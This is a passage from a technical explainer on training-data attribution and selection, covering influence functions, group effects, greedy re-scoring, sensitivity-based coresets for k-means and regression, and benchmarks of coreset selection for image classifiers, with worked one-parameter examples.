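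They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and scored about five million sentences for each property with GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. The baseline was BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query.

Four of the properties were grammatical. The model had to prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", "Which girls ran?" to "Which ran girls?", and "I'm not playing anymore" to "I'm playing anymore". With the two largest training sets, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every property except the "there are" sentences. The filters may have missed some of those sentences, and the models learned them easily.

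To rank the training sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each one's influence on the wrong test sentence from its influence on the right one. They then checked how many of the top ten came from the removed set. For the largest model, the best results were:

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| "Which girls ran?" and "not … anymore" | up to 51% |
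| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest overall. In a smaller comparison, the extra correction in EK-FAC hardly improved the results.

Keyword search found sentences with "himself" perfectly, while the best influence method reached 30%. The two test sentences differ only in that word, so subtracting one from the other makes "himself" the search target. Keyword search equalled the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other properties.

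Many of the top sentences without the property still contained part of it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which, for 15 grammatical properties, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. So a low percentage in the table doesn't mean that the remaining sentences were useless.

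Facts were harder to isolate. The test used 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Only 601 of these pairs appeared together at least ten times in the general corpus, and 3,221 in a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on these facts by less than four percentage points, from 18.8% for the general corpus and 20.5% for Wikipedia. Removing them also helped with some questions, because a model that had never seen "Warsaw" could no longer give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia clearly depended on the removed sentences.

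For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Rescaling all gradients to the same length caused another problem. It stops a few very large gradients from dominating but gives short text fragments too much weight. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The subtraction also requires a matching wrong answer, which a teacher may not have. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, the rankings stayed much the same for facts, "there are" sentences and "Which girls ran?", but this was not enough for "himself" or "anymore". Each model was also trained only once, so the results include some of the training noise that affected the ImageNet experiment.

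### Scores add, effects do not

Each example changes how the learner responds to the others, so the effects of examples don't add up. Choosing a set by sorting the influence scores ignores these interactions.

Suppose the teacher of the one-parameter learner wants to raise θ as far as possible with two examples from the pool A = (1,6), B = (3,6) and C = (2,5). Their influence scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, so a ranking picks B and C. The results for each pair are:

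| Pair | Sum of scores | Predicted θ | Actual θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.65 |
| A and B | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.70 |
| A and C | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.73 |

The ranking puts the worst pair first and the other two pairs in the wrong order. B has the largest gradient, but its input of 3 also adds 9 to the Hessian. Adding B and C raises the Hessian to 23, but the scores are still calculated with a Hessian of 10.

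Influence estimates err in the opposite direction when examples are removed. Removing (1,2) alone from the learner's original three examples lowers θ by 0.11, and removing (2,3) alone lowers it by 0.33. Removing both lowers it by 0.60, more than the sum of 0.44, because the remaining data constrain θ less. The influence estimate for the pair is only 0.30.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that these errors often leave the ranking of groups intact. They trained logistic regression on five datasets and removed 1,700 different groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they chose many groups whose members were similar or had strong influence in the same direction. The estimates were often far off, and usually too small, but their rank correlation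 with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

The Newton step described earlier corrects the underestimates. For the pair (1,2) and (2,3), it gives the exact change, 3/5 = 0.60. It is exact for any quadratic loss, but needs a new Hessian inverse for every group. Koh and colleagues proved that estimated and actual effects stay related in some cases, such as removing several copies of one example. They also built counterexamples, so the high correlations they found on their datasets are not guaranteed on others.

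Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a correction for how the examples in a group interact. When half the training data was removed from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction raised the correlation between estimated and true effects by more than 55% compared with adding up individual scores.

Applying the same idea to the one-parameter learner means multiplying the summed scores by 1 − h/10, where h is what the group adds to the Hessian. The estimated changes are 0.55 for A and C, 0 for A and B, and −0.45 for B and C. This ranks the pairs correctly, but the sizes are inaccurate because these examples change the Hessian too much for a second-order formula. In deep networks, neither the original nor the corrected formula gave good estimates of group effects.

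Newer methods still predict group effects poorly in language models. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compared summed scores with the results for 256 subsets of the training data, using models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The correlations were only 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGRA, an efficient gradient-based influence method, and 0.08 to 0.10 for a keyword method. The paper's own method, which learns how subsets of the data shift a model's internal activations, reached 0.16 to 0.18. It also assumes that individual influences add up, as Dagli and colleagues state.

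### Re-scoring after each choice

Retraining and re-scoring after each choice can prevent overshooting, and it also accounts for some interactions between examples. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) analyses this method for removing training examples in linear regression. Ranking fails there because it scores each example only against the full training set, while re-scoring uses the data that remain after the earlier choices.

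In the pool above, the teacher first picks B, which takes θ to 1.47 and the Hessian to 19. The new scores are 0.24 for A and 0.22 for C, so the teacher adds A and reaches 1.70. That is better than the 1.65 from ranking, but short of the 1.73 that A and C would give. *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that re-scoring finds the best pair in certain cases where two influential examples partly cancel. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires the strongest single example to be in the best pair, and B is not.

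*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an exact method for a broad class of problems where the effect is a single ratio, as it is for this learner. The teacher guesses the final θ, scores each candidate by x(y − θx), picks the top two, and uses the resulting θ as the next guess. Starting from θ = 1, the scores for A, B and C are 5, 9 and 6, so the teacher picks B and C, which give θ = 1.65. At that value the scores are about 4.3, 3.1 and 3.4, so the teacher picks A and C, which give θ = 1.73. Another round picks the same pair, so the search stops at the best answer.

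On several benchmark datasets from economics, biology and other fields, this method needed at most four rounds. Greedy selection usually came close to the best possible effect on these datasets, although it often chose different examples. Greedy re-scoring also works for models without such a formula, but choosing 100 examples one at a time takes 100 rounds of retraining, which loses most of the speed advantage of influence functions.

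## Coresets: small weighted sets that stand in for all the data

Each round of greedy re-scoring would be faster if the learner could retrain on a coreset, a small weighted set of examples that provably approximates the full dataset to within a stated error.

### The definition

Bachem and colleagues consider learning problems in which the total cost is a sum over the data points. Let Q be a candidate solution, such as a setting of the parameters, and let f_Q(x) be the cost of point x under that solution. The full dataset X then costs

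cost(X, Q) = Σ f_Q(x)

A coreset C gives each of its points a weight w(x), which can't be negative, and costs

cost(C, Q) = Σ w(x) f_Q(x)

It is an ε-coreset if, for every solution Q,

|cost(X, Q) − cost(C, Q)| ≤ ε cost(X, Q)

With ε = 0.1, the cost of every solution, good or bad, on the small set is within 10% of its cost on the full data. A set that meets this condition is called a strong coreset.

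In the running example, a solution is a slope θ. Leaving out the penalty and the factor of ½, the three examples cost

(θ − 2)² + (2θ − 1)² + (2θ − 3)² = 9θ² − 20θ + 14

If we drop (1,2) and weight (2,1) by 0.875 and (2,3) by 1.375, the cost becomes 9θ² − 20θ + 13.25, which is 0.75 below the full cost at every θ. The relative error is largest where the full cost is smallest, at θ = 10/9. The full cost there is 2.89, so the relative error is 0.75/2.89, or 0.26. The two weighted examples are therefore a 0.26-coreset.

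This regression's solution depends on the data only through Σx² and Σxy, so the weights must satisfy two equations that keep these totals at 9 and 10. With its penalty added, the learner reaches θ = 1 on the coreset, exactly as it does on all three examples.

The coreset thus reproduces the learner's state rather than changing it. A teacher who wants θ = 2 still has to add an example, but can add it to the coreset instead of the full data. The coreset has the same totals as the full data, so adding (2,9) to either gives θ = 28/14 = 2.

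A set can bring the learner to the right parameters without being a coreset. The single example (1,2) also brings the learner to θ = 1, but at θ = 2 its loss is 0 whatever its weight, while the loss on the full data is 10.

Some problems allow coresets with no error. Chhaya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) call these accurate coresets in *Deterministic Coreset for Lp Subspace*. In regression with one parameter, the data affect the squared error only through three totals: Σx², Σxy and Σy². Carathéodory's theorem implies that three suitably weighted points can match all three totals, even if the dataset has a million points.

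### Solving the problem on the coreset

Let Q_X be the best solution for the full data and Q_C the best solution for the coreset. Bachem and colleagues prove that if ε is below 1/3, then

cost(X, Q_C) ≤ (1 + 3ε) cost(X, Q_X)

The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

cost(X, Q_C) ≤ cost(C, Q_C) / (1 − ε) ≤ cost(C, Q_X) / (1 − ε) ≤ cost(X, Q_X) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

The first step applies the coreset guarantee to Q_C, and the last applies it to Q_X. The middle step holds because Q_C minimizes the cost on the coreset. The factor (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) equals 1 + 2ε/(1 − ε), which is less than 1 + 3ε when ε is below 1/3. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.22 and the simpler bound is 1.3.

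The theorem limits the cost of the solution, and how far the parameters can move depends on the Hessian. In the running example without the penalty, the cost exceeds its minimum by 9 times the squared distance between θ and 10/9, so solving on a 0.1-coreset can shift the slope by at most 0.31.

Bachem and colleagues also define a weak coreset, whose guarantee holds only at Q_X. That is not enough for the proof, which also needs it at Q_C. If we keep only (1,2) with a weight of 3.66, the cost at θ = 10/9 is 2.89, the same as on the full data. But the best slope for that single point is θ = 2, which costs 10 on the full data, about 3.5 times the optimum. *Approximation Preserving Coresets* (2026) notes that weak coresets have no single definition, but that all versions must let us extract a nearly optimal solution.

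### Why a random sample can fail

The simplest candidate for a coreset is a uniform random sample of m of the n points, each with weight n/m. For any fixed solution, the sample's weighted loss equals the full data's loss on average, but a single sample can be far off.

Suppose n − 1 points lie at 0 and one lies at 1. A solution is a single centre, judged by the sum of squared distances from the points to it. With the centre at 0, the sum is 1, all of it from the lone point. If n is a million, a uniform sample of 10,000 points misses the lone point about 99% of the time, and the estimated sum is then 0. When the sample does include the point, the point usually gets a weight of 100, and the estimated sum is 100. The sample would need about 693,000 draws to have an even chance of including the lone point.

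### Sampling by sensitivity

The lone point is important because it can account for the entire cost. In 2010, Langberg and Schulman defined the sensitivity of a point as the largest share of the total cost that it can account for under any solution:

σ(x) = max over Q of f_Q(x) / cost(X, Q)

The lone point has sensitivity 1, reached when the centre is at 0. Each of the other points has sensitivity 1/(n − 1), reached when the centre is at 1. The sensitivities add up to 2, however many points there are.

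Exact sensitivities can be hard to compute, so the method uses an upper bound s(x) on each point's sensitivity. It draws m points, choosing x each time with probability p(x) = s(x)/S, where S is the sum of the bounds over all points, and gives each drawn point the weight 1/(m p(x)).

The inverse weights correct for the uneven sampling. A point that is ten times as likely to be drawn gets a tenth of the weight, so the expected cost of every solution still equals its cost on the full data.

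For a single known solution Q, the ideal probabilities would be proportional to f_Q(x), because every draw would then contribute the same amount and the estimate would have no error. Other solutions would need different probabilities, so sampling in proportion to sensitivity is a compromise that works for all of them. Since f_Q(x) is at most s(x) times the total cost, each draw contributes at most S/m of that total, which is 0.2% when S = 2 and m = 1,000 draws.

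For one given solution, the error stays below ε with probability 1 − δ if

m ≥ (S² / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

In the example, an error of 10% with 95% confidence takes 738 draws, whether the dataset has a thousand points or a billion.

A strong coreset has to work for infinitely many solutions at once. Similar solutions have similar costs, so we only need to control the error on a finite set of representative ones. The number of representatives depends on the pseudo-dimension d′, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. Bachem and colleagues show that the sample size then has to be on the order of S²(d′ + log(1/δ))/ε².

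In the running example, the sensitivities of (1,2), (2,1) and (2,3) are 0.38, 0.96 and 0.65. The largest occurs at θ = 18/11, where (2,1) accounts for 96% of the total squared error. The three sensitivities again add up to 2, and the coreset above keeps the two examples with the highest sensitivities.

### Building a coreset for k-means

In k-means clustering, a solution is a set of k centres, and its error is the sum of each point's squared distance from its nearest centre. Finding the sensitivities exactly would mean searching over all sets of k centres, so Bachem and colleagues use a rough solution to compute upper bounds on them.

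D² sampling finds the rough solution. It picks a random data point as the first centre, then draws each further centre from the data with probability proportional to the point's squared distance from the nearest centre so far. The expected cost is at most 8(log₂ k + 2) times the optimum, and taking the best of several runs makes a bad result unlikely.

In a data set of 100 points on a line, 49 are at −1, 49 at 1, one at 99 and one at 101. With k = 2, the best centres are 0 and 100, which give a total squared distance of 100. D² sampling will probably start in the large cluster, say at −1. It then weights points by their squared distance from −1, so it has a 99% chance of choosing one of the two far points as the second centre. If it chooses 99, the rough solution has a total squared distance of 200, which is α = 2 times the optimum.

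Now consider a point x in a rough cluster of n_x points with centre b. If a solution has no centre near x, then either x is far from b or the solution has no centre near b. In the second case, the other points in the cluster tend to be expensive too, so x can't account for much of the total. Applying the triangle inequality twice turns this into the bound

s(x) = 2α d(x,b)²/R + 4αr/R + 4/n_x

where d(x,b) is the distance from x to b, R is the total cost of the rough solution and r is the average cost in the cluster. The bound is high for points far from their centre, in widely spread clusters or in small ones.

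Adding it up over all the points gives S = 6α + 4k. (Bachem and colleagues print the second term without the k, but their own terms add up to 6α + 4k.) In the example, S is 12 + 8 = 20, and the two far points account for 4.24 of it. Each draw therefore has a 21% chance of picking one of them, compared with 2% under uniform sampling. In a sample of 20, the chance of missing both falls from 67% to under 1%.

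If the sample missed both, its best centres would be −1 and 1, with a cost of 0, but the true cost of that solution is 19,604.

We could calculate α here because we knew the optimum. In general one has to use the proven factor, which is much larger and makes the sampling less efficient. *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means* (Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) uses a version without α that divides half of the probability equally among the clusters and the other half according to cost. This gives the two far points a combined chance of 26%.

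### How small a coreset can be

For k-means in d dimensions, the construction by Bachem and colleagues needs on the order of dk³ log k/ε² points. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it grows quickly with the number of clusters.

Later work removed the dimension and reduced the power of k. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case size is the smaller of

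k^1.5/ε² and k/ε⁴

Bansal and colleagues proved that sensitivity sampling reaches this size. A more complicated method had already done so, but sensitivity sampling is easier to implement and was faster in experiments.

Huang, Li and Wu had shown that the second expression is necessary when ε is at least about k^(−1/4). In October 2026, Hu, Huang and colleagues settled the remaining case, where the first expression is smaller, in *Tight Coreset Bounds for (k, z)-Clustering in Euclidean and Doubling Metrics*. They built a dataset for which every much smaller subset fails, however it is weighted, because for some set of k centres the omitted points contribute noticeably less or more to the clustering objective than the weights imply.

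For 100 clusters and an error of 10%, the formula gives 100,000 points. The true number also depends on the constants, so the formula is more useful for showing how the size grows. For example, halving the error takes four times as many points.

Most data are easier than the worst case. Bansal and colleagues call a dataset stable if using one fewer centre raises the best cost by at least a constant factor. In the 100-point example, going from two centres to one raises the best cost from 100 to 19,700. For stable data, sensitivity sampling needs only about k/ε² points, even if the user doesn't know the data are stable.

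Uniform sampling is sometimes good enough. Hu, Huang and Xu (2026), in *When is Uniform Sampling Optimal?*, consider data drawn from k round, bell-shaped clouds of similar weight and spread. If the dimension is at least about log k, a uniform sample of about k/ε² points is a strong coreset, even when the clouds overlap. If the clouds are stretched instead of round, a uniform sample may need the full worst-case size. In the examples above, uniform sampling failed because a few points lay far from all the others.

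The size of a coreset also depends on which solutions it has to cover. *Coresets for Capacitated Clustering via Dual Concentration* (2026) studies k-means with a limit on how many points can be assigned to each centre, and its coresets need about k/ε⁶ points.

For least-squares regression, about d/ε² points are enough, where d counts the input columns and the label. Chhaya and colleagues give an algorithm that uses no randomness, adding one weighted example at a time and keeping the set's loss between two limits for every solution. Earlier work did this for squared errors. Chhaya and colleagues extended it to errors raised to any power p of at least 1, with a set of size d^max(1, p/2)/ε².

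The union of coresets for two datasets is a coreset for both together, so several machines can each summarise their own data and the results can be pooled. Compressing a coreset again adds to the error. Two rounds at 10% each give an overall error of up to 21%.

### Why the guarantee breaks down for neural networks

Some problems have no small coresets. Bachem and colleagues give the example of fitting two planes to points in three-dimensional space, where a coreset must grow in proportion to the dataset.

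Large neural networks are in a similar position. Suppose a network is flexible enough to fit all the training examples but one, whichever one is left out. Each example then accounts for the whole loss under some setting of the parameters, so every sensitivity is 1 and the total is n. Sensitivity sampling then picks every example with equal probability, and a coreset that works for every setting has to include all of them.

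Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling*, prove a weaker guarantee for neural networks. They represent each example by an embedding, a list of numbers from a model that can be much smaller than the learner. They assume that the losses of two examples in the same cluster differ by at most a constant λ times a power of the distance between their embeddings.

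Their method clusters the embeddings and computes the learner's loss only at the k cluster centres. It then samples about 1/ε² examples, favouring those that are far from their centre or whose centre has a high loss. With high enough probability, the weighted loss of the sample differs from the total loss by at most

ε × (total loss + 2λΦ)

where Φ is the cost of the clustering. Some such assumption is necessary. If one unknown example has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, nobody can estimate the total without checking most of the data.

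This guarantee covers only the current model, whereas a strong coreset's guarantee covers every model that training might pass through. Axiotis and colleagues argue that a sample with the right loss contains typical examples, so training on it should resemble training on everything. This is plausible but unproven. In their experiments, the method beat other selection methods, by more than four percentage points of accuracy on pictures of clothing.

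### What deep-learning researchers call coreset selection

In deep learning, "coreset selection" usually means any method that keeps part of the training set. Three kinds are common. (A fourth, bilevel selection, judges a subset by the model it produces, which links it to influence functions.)

Gradient matching selects a weighted subset to make its total gradient close to that of the full data. CRAIG (Mirzasoleiman et al., 2020) picks examples whose gradients resemble those of many others, and weights each by the number it represents. GradMatch (Killamsetty et al., 2021) builds the subset step by step to reduce the remaining mismatch.

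A coreset may match the full data's gradient at the parameters where the gradients were calculated but not at others. In the running example, the three examples have gradients of −2, −2 and −6 at θ = 0, which add up to −10. The example (2,3) alone matches this total when it has a weight of 1.67. At θ = 1, however, the weighted example contributes −3.33 while the full data contribute −1, and a learner trained on it ends at 1.30 instead of 1. The coreset of two examples matches the full data's gradient at every θ.

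Difficulty scores rank examples by how hard they are to learn. The EL2N score is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training, averaged over several networks. If the first of three classes is correct, a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.37, while a prediction of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 1.21. The forgetting score counts how many times during training the network goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. Both methods normally keep the examples with the highest scores.

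Geometric methods choose examples by their positions in a network's feature space. The k-center method repeatedly takes the example farthest from those already chosen. Herding keeps the average of the chosen examples close to the average of all the data. Suppose the features are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with an average of 3.2, and both methods start with 3. The k-center method then chooses 10 and 0, while herding chooses 2 and 1.

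Axiotis and colleagues point out that the k-center method tends to pick outliers. Sener and Savarese proved a bound for the method in 2018, but the proof assumes a particular structure in the labels and a model that fits the selected subset perfectly.

### Does selection save time?

A selection method has to examine the data before it can discard any. CRAIG needs gradients, EL2N needs several briefly trained networks, and Herding needs features. Most comparisons leave out this computation and report only the accuracy for a given subset size.

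In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) counted selection time and training time together. They tested 11 selectors, two of them random, on four image datasets of 6,000 to 1.28 million training images each. They released the results of 1,674 runs, nearly all of which trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, from scratch.

The experiments used eight time budgets for each of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small pictures. Within each budget, every method used the tested combination of subset size and training length that gave it the highest accuracy. The simple alternatives were a random subset, a new random subset in each pass through the data, and a shorter run on all the data.

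A simple method won all 16 comparisons. At the smallest time budgets, most of the sophisticated selectors could not finish choosing examples. On CIFAR-10, selection took between 84 and 241 seconds, while the smallest budget was 64 seconds. Training on a random 70% of the images reached 85.2% accuracy within those 64 seconds. At larger budgets, the selectors had time to finish but were still 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the simple method.

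On ImageNet, Liu and Han compared runs that took about 17 hours in total:

| Method | Share of data | Selection (hours) | Training (hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened training on all data | 100% | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
| Random subset, balanced by class | 70% | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.12% |
| k-center | 50% | 5.0 | 12.4 | 63.87% |
| Forgetting | 50% | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.24% |
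| EL2N | 50% | 9.1 | 8.0 | 61.30% |

The first three results are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs. CRAIG and GradMatch are missing because their computational requirements grow with the square of the number of images in a class. With about 10 hours, the first three methods ranked in the same order, and Herding did nearly five points worse than full-data training.

Choosing a smaller subset saves little selection time, because Herding spent at least 95% of that time scanning the full dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, training on a 10% subset chosen by Herding gave accuracy 3.9 points higher than training on a random 10%, but took 2.65 times as long. Training on a random 14% would have given the same accuracy, and Herding's selection time would have been enough to train on a random 30%.

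### Hardest-first selection at small fractions

Some selectors did worse than random selection even when the time they took was ignored. When EL2N was used to keep the hardest 5% of CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from each class, a network trained on those examples reached 15% accuracy. The worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%, and guessing gives 10%.

Liu and Han calculated the scores after one pass through the data, earlier in training than the method's inventors did. Scoring after 20 passes raised the accuracy to 32%, but random subsets reached 62% in the same test.

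The hardest images tend to be unusual. On ImageNet, 48% of the images EL2N selected were among the 20% farthest from the centre of their class. A network trained on this selection gets few typical examples. EL2N also doesn't use inverse weights, which stop unusual points from counting too much in sensitivity sampling.

Difficulty was a more useful criterion for choosing examples when the subsets were larger. The forgetting score often ranked first when methods kept at least half the data, but the methods differed little at those sizes.

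### What defenders of selection can answer

The test covers only choosing a subset once and then training an image classifier on it from scratch. It doesn't cover language models or methods that change the subset during training. The classes in the four main datasets are also of roughly equal size, so a random subset is unlikely to miss an important group. Selection should help more on data with small, important clusters, like the two far points in the k-means example.

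The 16 comparisons aren't independent either, because they share many of the same runs. Some margins are also narrow. When Liu and Han varied each selection and training time at random by up to 10%, a sophisticated selector won at least one comparison in 17% of the trials on CIFAR-10 and 9% on Tiny ImageNet. They also used one learning rate throughout, and a single trial with a lower rate suggested that the original was too high for short runs. The lower rate helped random subsets in that trial, but Liu and Han didn't test it on the other methods.

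Faster selection would not have changed which methods won the 16 comparisons, because Herding lost them on accuracy. When Liu and Han recalculated the comparisons with Herding's selection time set to zero, the same simple methods won. In a small trial on Tiny ImageNet, they also tried to speed up selection by letting Herding scan only half of the images. It kept 92% of its advantage over random selection for a 5% subset and 73% for a 10% subset.

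Choosing a subset takes computing time, but someone who trains many models on it only has to choose it once, provided it suits all of them. A random subset of the same size saves just as much training time, so the chosen subset is only worthwhile if it gives more accurate models. Subsets chosen by herding often did. After Liu and Han corrected a sign error in a widely used software library, herding's accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10 rose from 66.4% to 72.2%, so earlier comparisons that relied on that code understated how well it works.

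Selection is easier to justify when the number of examples is limited, for instance because experts have to label each one. It should then be compared with a random subset of the same size, and the selection method can't use labels. Schuller and Ganacim (2026) designed a method for this situation in *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*. They divide the data into equal blocks, swap examples between blocks so that those within a block lie far apart, and pick one block at random. Every example has the same chance of selection, so averages over the subset are unbiased, as they are for a uniform sample. A faster version took 153 seconds to process 4.2 million embeddings.

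The method matched or beat uniform sampling in average accuracy at every subset size on four datasets. The largest clear gain was on handwritten digits, where training on 0.5% of the data gave 88.4% accuracy instead of 86.4%. But the features for the digits and for CIFAR-10 came from a network trained on all the labels, which someone paying for labels wouldn't have. The features for the other two datasets needed no such labels, and the gains there at 1% of the data were 0.20 percentage points for film reviews and 0.13 for photographs of faces.

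## How the three methods differ and where they coincide

One could describe machine teaching, influence functions and coresets as ways to choose a few additional examples that bring a model to a desired state. This description fits machine teaching, where the teacher picks a target such as θ = 2 and adds an example such as (2,9) to reach it.

Influence functions estimate the effect of a given example on the learner, so a teacher who wants to use them to reach a chosen state has to work backwards, scoring many candidates and taking the best. The ranking alone doesn't show how many to take.

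A coreset replaces the full dataset rather than adding to it, and a learner trained on it does almost as well as one trained on all the data. Selecting a coreset counts as bringing a learner to a chosen state only if that state is the model trained on the full dataset.

The table compares the basic form of each method.

| | Machine teaching | Influence functions | Coresets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chosen parameters or behaviour | None built in; the user picks a quantity to move | Nearly the same loss as the full data |
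| Data allowed | Invented examples or a candidate pool | Any example with a computable gradient | Weighted examples, usually from the full dataset |
| Knowledge of the learner | Loss, penalty, existing data and training procedure | Trained parameters, gradients and Hessian | Loss function and range of candidate solutions |
| Validity | Global: holds after full retraining | Local: holds near the current parameters | Global: holds for every candidate solution |
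| Guarantee | Exact when a formula exists, otherwise depends on the search | Exact only for vanishingly small changes in weight | Error of at most ε, often with high probability |
| Cost | Often NP-hard, with a training run for each set tried | One inverse-Hessian calculation, then one gradient per example | At least one pass through the data, often with a rough solution first |

Influence functions and coresets also treat redundant examples differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a coreset as a sufficient set of examples, while most influence methods look for necessary ones, whose removal would hurt the model. If the ridge regression learner trains on nine copies of (1,2), it gets θ = 18/10 = 1.8. Removing one copy lowers θ only to 1.78, so no single copy is necessary. But one copy with a weight of 9 also gives 1.8, so it is a perfect coreset.

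### How many examples match the full data?

In machine teaching terms, a coreset is a teaching set chosen from a pool. The pool is the full dataset, the target is the full-data solution, and the teacher may weight the examples. A strong coreset does more than this teaching problem requires, because it closely approximates the full-data objective for every solution, not just the best one.

A teacher who only wants to match the best solution needs fewer examples. *Data Selection for ERMs* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2025) works out how many for several empirical risk minimisers (ERMs), learners that choose the parameters with the lowest training loss. If the model has d parameters and the loss on each example is strictly convex, d + 1 weighted examples are always enough, however large the dataset.

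The examples' gradients, each a list of d numbers, add up to zero at the full-data solution. By Carathéodory's theorem, some d + 1 of them also cancel when suitably weighted, so training on those examples with those weights leads to the same minimum.

Linear regression with d parameters can need 2d weighted examples, because the squared error on one example is flat in any direction that leaves its prediction unchanged. For example, a model with two parameters might have four training examples, where the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) have the label 2, and (−1,0) and (0,−1) have the label 1. Each parameter affects the predictions for only two of the examples, and the teacher needs both to bring that parameter to its best value of ½, so it can't drop any of the four.

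With d examples, the loss can be up to d + 1 times the minimum, and with fewer than d it can be arbitrarily many times the minimum. The one-parameter learner without its penalty needs at most two examples, which is the size of the coreset in the previous section. For ten parameters, 20 weighted examples are enough to reproduce the best solution. Reproducing the loss of every solution exactly can take 66, because the squared error then depends on 66 separate totals.

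For data that a hyperplane can separate, d + 1 unweighted examples are enough for an SVM to classify everything correctly. With d or fewer, it can do no better than guessing on some datasets.

Weights matter more when the learner estimates an average. The mean of nine 0s and one 1 is 0.1, but five unweighted examples can only average 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. The best of these averages has a squared error 10/9 times the minimum. Hanneke and colleagues proved that the worst possible ratio for n unweighted examples is 2n/(2n − 1). With weights, two examples give the mean exactly: a 0 with weight 0.9 and a 1 with weight 0.1.

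These results show that small sets exist, but the argument from cancelling gradients starts from the full-data solution, so someone who wants a small set to avoid full training can't use it directly.

### Greedy coreset selection picks the most influential example

Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, built coresets without knowing the full-data solution. They wrote the task as a bilevel problem, as in machine teaching:

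minimise L(θ̂(w)) subject to θ̂(w) = the θ that minimises Σ wᵢℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, wᵢ is its weight, and L is the total loss on the full dataset. At most m of the weights may be above zero. The learner trains on the coreset, and the teacher judges the result on all the data.

The algorithm starts with one random example. It then repeatedly finds the best weights for the examples it has and adds the example that would reduce L fastest if given a little weight.

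To find that example, suppose we give example k a small weight. The derivation of the influence formula shows that the learner's parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ, where H is now the Hessian of the coreset's weighted loss. By the chain rule, L changes at the rate

−∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

This is the influence score of example k when the quantity of interest is the full-data loss. The algorithm therefore always adds the example with the most helpful score.

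We can try this on the one-parameter learner without its penalty. If the first example is (2,3), the learner starts at θ = 1.5, where ∇L is 3.5 and H is 4. The example (1,2) has a gradient of −0.5, so giving it weight would raise L at a rate of 0.44. The example (2,1) has a gradient of 4, so giving it weight would lower L at a rate of 3.5, and the algorithm adds it. The best weights for (2,3) and (2,1) are in the ratio 11 to 7, which brings θ to the full-data solution of 10/9. The previous section's coreset has the same two examples in the same proportions.

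The scores have to be computed from the learner trained on the coreset, because ∇L is zero at the full-data solution and every example would score zero there.

The proof assumes that the coreset's loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex. Strict convexity means there is only one minimum, so θ̂(w) is a well-defined function of the weights. The formula also needs an invertible Hessian, which strict convexity doesn't guarantee. For example, θ⁴ is strictly convex but has no curvature at its minimum. The condition can easily fail early in the selection, when a model may have more parameters than the coreset has examples. A penalty on the parameters prevents this.

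The equivalence covers only the choice of the next example. Scoring all the examples once and taking the top m can give a different set from the algorithm's, because the algorithm adjusts the weights and recalculates the scores after each addition. Borsos and colleagues show that if the full-data loss is a smooth, convex function of the weights, the gap to the best achievable loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They have no such guarantee for neural networks and describe the method there as a heuristic.

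It was also too slow to use directly on a neural network. One update of the weights took a minute for a ResNet-18, so Borsos and colleagues chose the examples with a simpler model that approximates how the network trains. This made each update 200 times faster, but choosing more than 500 examples still took a lot of computation.

The experiments used networks that learned a series of tasks and could keep only a few images from earlier tasks to review. With 100 stored images of handwritten digits, the network reached 95.9% accuracy when the method chose the images and 92.8% when they were chosen at random. The advantage was larger with 50 images (91.8% against 85.2%) and smaller with 200 (97.1% against 95.1%). On small colour photographs, the scores were 37.6% and 36.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. All the images had equal weights, so the results are evidence about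 the selection rule but not the weighting.

*Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (2023) drops the weights, so each example is either in the coreset or not. Because that choice has no gradient, the method adjusts each example's probability of inclusion instead.

### The same rule with other targets

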